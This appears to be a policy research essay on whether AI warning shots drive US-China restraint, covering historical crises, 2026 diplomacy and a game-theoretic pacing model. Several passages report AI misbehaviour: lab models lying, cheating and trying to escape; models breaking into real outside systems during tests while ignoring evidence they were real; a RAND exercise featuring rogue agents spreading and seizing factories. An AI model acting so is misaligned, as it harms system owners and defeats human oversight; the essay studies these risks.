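In the autumn of 1983, relations between the superpowers were at their worst in two decades. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. On 26 September a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. In early November NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet forces put some of their nuclear-armed aircraft on alert.

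On 10 October 1983 President Reagan saw an advance copy of "The Day After", a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". On 18 November he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one. About 100 million Americans watched the film on 20 November. On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech calling for dialogue with Moscow.

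The diary is unusually direct evidence of how a warning affects a leader. The political scientist Beth Fischer has argued that fear of accidental war led Reagan to change course. Other factors could also explain the change. Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for years, and George Shultz, his secretary of state, had been urging talks since early 1983. An American military build-up had made Reagan more confident about negotiating, and he faced an election in November 1984. The film made what he already knew about nuclear war harder to ignore, without giving him new facts.

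Historians also disagree about how close the two sides came to war. A review by the president's intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the Soviet alarm over Able Archer had been real and the risk serious. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles argued that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was imminent.

A warning can prepare a leader to negotiate, but the other side also has to want an agreement. Reagan's fear wasn't enough to produce one. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles three days after the film's broadcast, in protest at new American missiles in Europe. The two governments signed a treaty eliminating those missiles in December 1987, more than two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

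### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later. On 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires states to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, and the other covers helping each other after an accident.

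Of the four cases, Chernobyl is the most likely to have caused an agreement. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which addressed the Soviet government's failure to alert other countries promptly. Until then, states had only voluntary guidelines.

Preparation was a large part of why the negotiations after Chernobyl moved so quickly. The IAEA had both Cold War blocs as members and employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. It had published guidelines the year before, so negotiators had a text to start from. Gorbachev was also promising more openness and needed to repair the damage done by the initial Soviet silence about the accident.

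The convention also required very little. It didn't limit any country's reactors, and it left the reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. An exploding reactor gives its owner no advantage over a rival, so Chernobyl was almost purely evidence of danger. Most AI incidents also show a capability that could give its owner an advantage.

### What makes a warning effective

Major change in global institutions requires a crisis, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), but many crises change nothing. Past cases suggest four conditions that help turn a warning into an international agreement: a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, an available response, and an institution ready to act.

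| | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Available response | Institution ready to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island, 1979** (American reactor accident) | Yes | No | Yes, mostly through national rules | IAEA | No treaty; voluntary IAEA safety reviews |
| **Ozone hole, 1985** | Probable | Yes | Substitutes for the harmful chemicals | UN Environment Programme | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
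| **Chernobyl, 1986** | Yes | Yes | Notification and assistance | IAEA | Two conventions in five months |
| **Covid-19, 2020** | Disputed | Yes | Vaccines, but no agreement on sharing them | World Health Organization | Pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

These cases are too few and too famous to test the conditions properly, and none of the agreements required a state to give up a military advantage. The ozone treaty became easier once the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes and stopped opposing limits. Governments that feel they are in an AI race have no such substitute for winning it. AI incidents may also fail the first condition, because investigators can struggle to tell whether a model acted on its own, followed a user's instructions, or had poor safeguards.

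Research on American politics supports only some of these conditions. In a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda, the political scientist John Kingdon described problems, solutions and politics as three separate streams. Policy can change during a short window when they come together. A *focusing event*, such as a disaster, can open that window, but Kingdon thought such an event usually needed an "accompaniment", meaning a concern or proposal that people already had in mind.

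Thomas Birkland narrowed the term "focusing event" to sudden, rare events that cause or threaten harm and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. However, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) stresses that an event may produce no policy change at all.

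When the attacks of 11 September 2001 created an opportunity to change policy, lawmakers used proposals that were already available, whether or not they addressed the cause. Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, which contained many measures that conservatives had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year later. The hijackers had got through weak airport screening and flimsy cockpit doors, but the aviation debate covered a much wider range of old proposals.

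The same could happen after an AI disaster. If the proposals officials have ready are export controls and bigger budgets for cyber operations, those are likely to pass. People who want restraint need a specific proposal, and allies in government, before the disaster.

Birkland's work gives further reason to doubt that a clear cause helps an event change policy. He once thought that disasters clarified what had gone wrong, but now thinks each side can fit an event to its own story. After Three Mile Island, for example, the nuclear industry argued that the accident proved its safety systems worked. Vagueness can even help, because people who disagree about a problem can still support the same measure. Two events close together also influence policy more than one does, as when letters containing anthrax followed the September 11 attacks within weeks.

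Birkland measured effects over the two years after an event, and says nobody can predict how much attention an event will get. His evidence comes mainly from domestic American policy, where Congress can act alone, but a US president who wanted a mutual pause would need China to respond to the same event.

### What American officials chose in a simulated AI crisis

RAND has tested how Americans with government experience might react to a loss of control of AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a two-hour exercise, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants were seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run had government experience, compared with one of the 12 people in the third.

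Participants played the president's top national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories.

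What participants wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

- **China.** They would treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They would build a broad international coalition and want China in it.
- **A rogue AI.** They would cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

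Participants saw the military and cooperative responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Misidentifying the attacker could therefore start a conflict with the country whose help the United States most needed. Whoever they blamed, participants favoured strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

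The four groups found that they lacked most of what they needed. They had no quick way to trace an AI attack or study the AI behind it, and they didn't know which systems they could shut down or what that would do to the economy. They wanted backups for critical infrastructure, and one group pointed out that the AI might have compromised their communications. All four groups wanted a way to attack the rogue AI, with ideas ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also thought cooperation with China would be vital and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis.

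In every run, some participants also wanted to develop AI faster for cyberdefence. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five sets of plans that participants asked for, none of which would limit the development of more powerful AI. Even a disaster caused by runaway AI may therefore increase demand for AI.

RAND's researchers invented the crisis, so the exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is. Nobody played the Chinese government, and participants could recommend cooperation without facing political consequences. The exercise is better evidence about what the US government lacks than about what a president would do. It does suggest that many American officials would see a rogue AI as an enemy they shared with China if they were sure they faced one.

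### Why warnings might fail

Many people who expect AI to become extremely dangerous don't think a warning will save anyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survived would probably come from a much weaker system, so it might not persuade them to fear a stronger one.

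Early signs of danger can also look harmless. In laboratory tests, models have lied, cheated and tried to escape, but only some of the time and in artificial situations. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares such a failure to a death threat from a small child. By the time models make more serious attempts, people may be used to hearing about them. In August 2025, the online supplement called the response so far a collective shrug, but the AI incidents of 2026 were harder to ignore.

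People might also notice a warning but draw the wrong lesson or fail to act on it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak caused Covid-19. The pandemic drew attention to laboratory safety, but by August 2025 governments had done little together to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous. James, Dharmadhikari and Leklem studied 21 biological warning events and found that governments usually recognised them but rarely adopted binding rules in response. Their paper came from a hackathon, a short research competition, so it is weak evidence.

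Some sceptics expect that even a severe event would barely change their minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that asked about a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion of damage. People sceptical of AI risk thought this would raise their estimate of the danger from 0.10% to 0.25%. But these were predictions, and people who live through a disaster may respond more strongly than they expected.

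The main reply is that human extinction from AI would kill leaders too, whereas they usually survive a reactor accident or a flood. A leader who understood this might treat AI like the threat of war and act without waiting for a disaster.

Nuclear weapons are the best test of this argument, and they support only half of it. Leaders took the danger seriously and knew they were targets, but they still built the weapons because they were more afraid of facing them unarmed. Between 1944 and 1951, the atomic bomb led people to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected its conditions and had a bomb by 1949. Effective treaties took another two decades of escalation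 and the near miss over Cuba, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* points out.

Leaders also had less room to doubt the danger of nuclear weapons. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. The danger AI poses to leaders themselves will change their behaviour only if they believe it is real. Warning shots might convince them, but sceptics expect these either not to happen or to be misread.

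### When examples are exaggerated

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. News outlets around the world reported the story. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Anyone who had repeated the story to a sceptical official now looked unreliable.

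False alarms can make an adviser's warnings much less informative. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous and asks an adviser who flags 90% of dangerous models. If the adviser also flags 10% of safe ones, a warning should raise the official's estimate to 50%. If the adviser flags 60% of safe ones, the same warning should raise it to only 14%.

Researchers can protect their credibility by explaining what they told the model to do, how often it misbehaved, and what would have had to go wrong for anyone to get hurt. They should also avoid exaggerating an AI system's abilities to show how dangerous it is, because this may mainly convince officials that their country needs to have it first. Inflated estimates of Soviet missiles similarly spurred American missile-building in the 1950s.

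## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed in US and Chinese policy

In 2026, AI models found previously unknown flaws in software and broke into real companies' systems during tests. Over the same months, the United States and China went from having no official talks on AI to setting up a dialogue. They also agreed to create an incident channel, through which each government can warn the other of serious AI incidents. They didn't agree to slow AI development, and both moved to tighten control over who could obtain their AI technology. The year is the best test so far of whether examples of danger change what these two governments do, although they also had other reasons to talk.

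### The talks that stalled in 2024

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks stalled. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) attributes this to mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

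Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for following it, regardless of what the other did.

The Geneva talks came out of a November 2023 summit at which Biden and Xi were trying to repair relations, and no dramatic AI incident prompted them. Better relations can therefore be enough to start AI talks, which makes it harder to credit the 2026 incidents with starting the next round.

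### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but it let selected organisations use the model to protect their own systems through Project Glasswing. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. MacCarthy and Schonander call the April announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks.

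A few days before Trump left for Beijing in May, American officials told reporters they would explore a new channel for regular talks about AI. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, a Bloomberg story, links that idea to the Mythos announcement. But according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Daily Signal, the two governments were already considering a wider agenda that included AI models behaving unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by criminals or terrorists using open-source tools.

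Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On the flight home, Trump said they had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. Asked which ones, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI.

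The official accounts don't support some news aggregators' reports that the leaders signed an AI safety pact in Beijing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists agreements on 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and more than 400 beef plants, but doesn't mention AI. The foreign ministry confirmed only that the two sides would talk, and in late July they still hadn't set the dates, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

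### Washington restricts its own companies' models

The US government imposed the first binding restrictions, on an American company. In June, Trump signed an executive order that the White House presented as a way to advance American AI and strengthen cybersecurity (*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly did not require companies to get a licence.

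The government also used compulsion that month. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. Access resumed on 1 July, but in mid-July Mythos 5 was available only to approved American users.

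OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to the technology news site The Information.

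These measures show that Washington will hold back a commercial AI model despite the cost to an American company. But the June order only restricted who could use the models and did not address whether Anthropic should have built them. It restricted Fable 5 even though that model already had safeguards against the misuse that Mythos had made people fear. American security agencies kept their access to advanced AI. The NSA was using Mythos, and in May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks.

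### The summer's break-ins and the incident channel

From late July to early September, several American AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly ignored evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. OpenAI, Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models.

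These incidents were closer to a loss of control than Mythos was, because the models did something their developers hadn't intended. Chinese officials could easily avoid applying the lesson to themselves, since all four companies were American.

Public alarm was growing too. ABC News reported that in September an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless safety risks, and that a senior safety researcher at the company put the chance that AI could kill everyone in the next decade at 10%. Anthropic and OpenAI announced slowdowns of their own. OpenAI also urged governments to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about threats.

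In New York on 20 September, Bessent similarly proposed to Chinese officials that Washington and Beijing notify each other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He told reporters that the world's two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency", and he presented the channel as a means of communication rather than a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen the issue. China didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

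Rumours in July suggested that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior party leaders, to the AI talks. Instead, Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Both sides sent economic officials, so they avoided the mismatch at Geneva, but the people leading the talks weren't AI specialists.

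Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Before the meeting, Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and he said China took the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post. Xi, however, publicly called for AI to remain under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) notes that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

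After the summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. The Chinese State Council announced the same two measures in almost identical words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts side by side. The main difference was the term for the technology. The White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still called it AI.

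The matching texts are much better evidence of an agreement than the scattered remarks after Beijing. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American model broke into a Chinese company during a test, Washington could decide that this wasn't a national security event, and the published text would give Beijing no basis for objecting. The two governments also announced no limits on training or releasing AI models.

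Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said the new dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. He warned that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

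Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC they had agreed that at least "minimum guardrails" would be good, but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. According to Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi called for more contact and coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control.

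The following day, Bessent told CNBC about a more specific understanding on military AI. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He said competition wouldn't affect this understanding.

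The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. Bessent spoke first of any military decision and then only of major operations. A drone that chose its own target in a battle people had already started would violate a rule about every decision, but perhaps not a rule about launching major operations. The word "involved" is also vague, since a commander who approved a list of targets in the morning could be said to be involved in every strike that day. Xinhua's summary of Xi's remarks on AI is more general, so the details of the military understanding come mainly from Bessent.

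The understanding might not change much even if both governments interpret it the same way, because most commanders already want to decide when a major operation begins. If either military cancelled a weapon or changed its orders because of what the leaders had agreed, that would be stronger evidence of restraint.

### Competition in the same months

The two governments took competitive steps around each of the three summits.

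| Summit | Steps towards cooperation | Competition around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | Agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI | US measures against distillation by Chinese firms; Chinese order for Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus |
| **Washington, September** | AI dialogue; agreement to set up an incident channel | US refusal to discuss chip controls; Chinese draft export controls three weeks later |
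| **Shenzhen, November** | Understanding on military decisions; undefined "minimum guardrails" | Tighter US chip controls three days earlier |

The November chip controls further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but had ordered few. He also treated the danger of AI as a reason to race, arguing that American companies needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

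It's hard to tell how much AI incidents influenced the new controls, because the controls extended a longstanding US policy and came during a controversy over alleged Chinese spying connected to Nvidia. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "groundless".

China's draft controls, announced on 16 October, covered 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. They would limit companies' deployment of certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies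 have to register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Like the American order against Anthropic's models, the draft treats advanced AI partly as a strategic good that should not leave the country without permission. But China's exemption for open-source technology leaves a large gap, because a company could still publish an open model that was good at hacking.

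The two countries are also building separate coalitions. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times. China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Officials at a G7 meeting discussed forming a rival coalition, led by the United States, to shape AI rules.

### The cryptography findings

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December they published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they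 had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

This request came closer than any other American measure reported in 2026 to asking companies to stop a line of AI research. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American communications, so it could have wanted to prevent harm, keep an advantage, or both. Weaknesses in encryption that the United States and China both use would endanger both countries. Warning Beijing could help it protect its systems, but would also help it close a gap that American spies might exploit.

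In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research. She supported careful disclosure but thought nobody could assume that discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, an American pause would protect people only until others found the same weaknesses.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had cut back the G20 agenda. Tariffs and the trade truce, which expires in January, are likely to take up much of the meeting. The meeting could also show whether the two governments will define the incidents they have promised to discuss.

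### Did the incidents cause the talks?

The timing suggests that Mythos influenced American policy. Trump had been president for more than a year without holding official AI talks with China. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, his officials were proposing a new channel. After the May summit, Bessent said he wanted to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, and Mythos had made the danger of their getting such models more obvious. Models had already broken into real systems when he proposed incident warnings.

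The evidence that the summer break-ins changed policy is weaker. Officials were already considering talks about unexpected model behaviour in early May, and the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue before companies disclosed any of the break-ins. The disclosures may have made an incident channel seem more urgent, but they didn't start the talks.

The two governments could talk about AI because their relations had improved more generally. After a severe trade confrontation in the spring of 2025, Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October and both sides began to de-escalate. The United States eased some restrictions on AI chips, and China suspended export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford University's DigiChina. AI became one of many subjects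 under discussion. In September 2026, for example, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The thaw doesn't fully explain the AI dialogue, because it was already under way when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, and they agreed to the dialogue only after Mythos. The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from better relations. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that Washington promoted the May summit as a set of practical deals and Beijing promoted it as a doctrine for the relationship. An AI dialogue suited both, since Washington could present it as a practical result and Beijing as a sign that two great powers were managing their rivalry. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, likewise described the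 summit as moving AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

Trade bargaining helps explain who led the AI talks and when they met. Bessent and He Lifeng were already negotiating over tariffs, and both the tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls were due to end on 10 November. A dialogue on AI gave the leaders something to announce while conceding little. They extended the truce by two months at the September summit.

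But China doesn't seem to have agreed to the AI dialogue in exchange for a trade concession. It wanted to discuss chip controls, and when the United States refused, it agreed to the incident channel anyway. Washington then tightened those controls just before Shenzhen, but Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI risks. The dialogue may have become valuable to both sides, or it may have required so little of them that neither could gain much by threatening to leave.

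Bessent has claimed that the American lead in AI made the talks possible. Chinese state media and commentators claimed instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing ground, particularly after China formed its 28 partnerships in July. Neither explanation fits the timing well. The United States was also ahead in 2025, when it held no such talks, and Trump and Xi had agreed to hold them two months before China formed the partnerships. A lead may have made American officials more comfortable about talking, but it doesn't explain why they changed course in the spring of 2026.

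The United States may also have wanted to learn about China's AI. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials said AI safety talks could reveal China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China could learn about the United States in the same way, and either government could find this useful without fearing a catastrophe.

The most likely explanation is that the thaw made AI talks possible, Mythos made them a priority for Washington, and the trade negotiations determined their timing and form. There is much less evidence that the incidents changed China's position. Xi had warned of AI's unprecedented risks in April 2025, a year before Mythos, and his calls for human control in September and November 2026 were similar. Beijing may simply have accepted an American proposal that fitted what it was already saying.

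### Restraint or tighter national control

Trump's support for limits on AI wavered over the year, which suggests that the incidents did not steadily increase his fear of a catastrophe. He spoke of working together on guardrails in May, wanted to leave AI as it was in September, and accepted undefined minimum guardrails in November while rejecting strong regulation. The September statement came after the break-ins and after AI executives had publicly warned of disaster. He said he resisted new guardrails to preserve American leadership.

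Xi sounded more willing to accept limits, but it's hard to tell what he would give up. China can call for human control without stopping the training of any model, and rules that slowed both countries might help whichever was behind. Neither leader publicly offered to slow his own country's AI development if the other did the same.

Both governments mostly restricted access to AI. The June order limited foreigners' use of Anthropic's models, the November rules limited China's use of American chips, and China's draft would limit exports of Chinese technology. These controls make sense if officials mainly fear that criminals or foreign governments will misuse AI. They do little to prevent a country's own laboratory from losing control of a model, because the laboratory can keep building it.

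The American testing framework could do more. It gives the government 30 days to look for dangerous behaviour in a model before release, and officials have shown with GPT-5.6 that they can persuade a company to limit a release. But the break-ins during tests showed that a model can cause harm before it is released, and a review at release would come too late to prevent that kind of accident.

Tighter national control could also make mutual restraint harder. Each government can study the other's public models, but it learns less when the best ones are available only to approved domestic users, as Mythos 5 was in mid-July. Keeping such a model from foreigners may stop some attacks, but it also leaves Beijing to guess how capable American AI is and how carefully Washington is controlling it.

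## Whether rivals can see and check each other's restraint

Two governments that both fear an AI catastrophe can still race if neither can tell whether the other is holding back. When the rivalry lasts for years, each government can hold back for as long as its rival does and speed up if its rival stops holding back, so restraint doesn't have to depend on trust alone. But the threat of speeding up deters cheating only if the government would notice the cheating in time, because a rival with a two-year head start might not care much about the response.

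### A model of pacing

Pacing means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping it permanently. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking AI companies would pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year at full speed adds one unit. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, safety work can keep up with companies that move at half speed.

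The danger depends on the more capable company. There is no risk while its capability is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the chance per year (the *hazard*) may grow the further capability exceeds the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing AI stays risky until safety work catches up with it.

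Before any disaster, company *i* earns profits at a rate of

exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ)

Here *A*ᵢ is the company's capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. The number *α* measures how much a company's progress raises its profits, and *β* measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both companies earn more when they advance together.

They compare two strategies. A company that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where the two companies stand:

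- **Level with its rival.** It races up to the safety threshold and then moves along it at speed *g*. If both companies are a little above the threshold, it pauses. If they are far above it, it races, because waiting for safety work would cost too much.
- **Behind.** It races until it catches up.
- **Ahead.** It decides how far above the threshold to go, then waits for safety work or its rival to catch up. With a large enough lead, it may never wait.

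### When racing and pacing are stable

Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.06. If both companies race, each one's profits grow by about 4% a year (*α* − *β*). If both pace, they grow by 2%. Racing together therefore gains them two percentage points of growth, which isn't worth a hazard of more than 2% a year. In general, joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

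hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Pacing is stable here because each company can see the other's speed and match it immediately. A company that breaks away gains no lead and only starts a joint race, which leaves it worse off if the hazard is above 2%. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint and still race, so this comparison alone doesn't show that pacing is stable.

But racing can also be stable at the same hazard. If a company's equally capable rival will race whatever happens, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival still crosses the safety threshold. Racing at every stage stops being stable only when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 5% in this example. Above that level, a company that is ahead and at the threshold does better to pace while its rival catches up, even if it expects a race afterwards.

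The table values each outcome as a multiple of a company's yearly profit at the start, with future profits discounted at 10% a year.

| Yearly hazard | Both pace | Both race | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 12.5 | 8.3 | Pacing only |

Between 2% and 5%, the companies are in something like a trust dilemma. They fear disaster enough to stay at a slower pace once both have slowed down, but not enough to slow down while each expects the other to keep racing.

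Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If *g* rises to 0.75, the two thresholds fall to 1% and 2.5%. But safety work can't end the race by itself. If the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety work moves almost as fast as AI. In that case, more patient companies are also more willing to pace, because the worst risks of a race come later. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the two thresholds.

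Starting late is a problem too. With the numbers above and a 3% hazard, two evenly matched companies already past the threshold would each do better to keep racing than to pause if safety work needed more than about 2.6 years to catch up.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI companies often use a model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only what a company has deployed. A company could then race in secret for *L* years while its rival paced, and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Once the rival found out, it would race too, but it would never close the gap because both would be moving at full speed.

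In the example, their formula gives these limits on how long the lag can be before secret racing pays:

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 2% | No lag at all |
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |
| 5% or more | Any lag |

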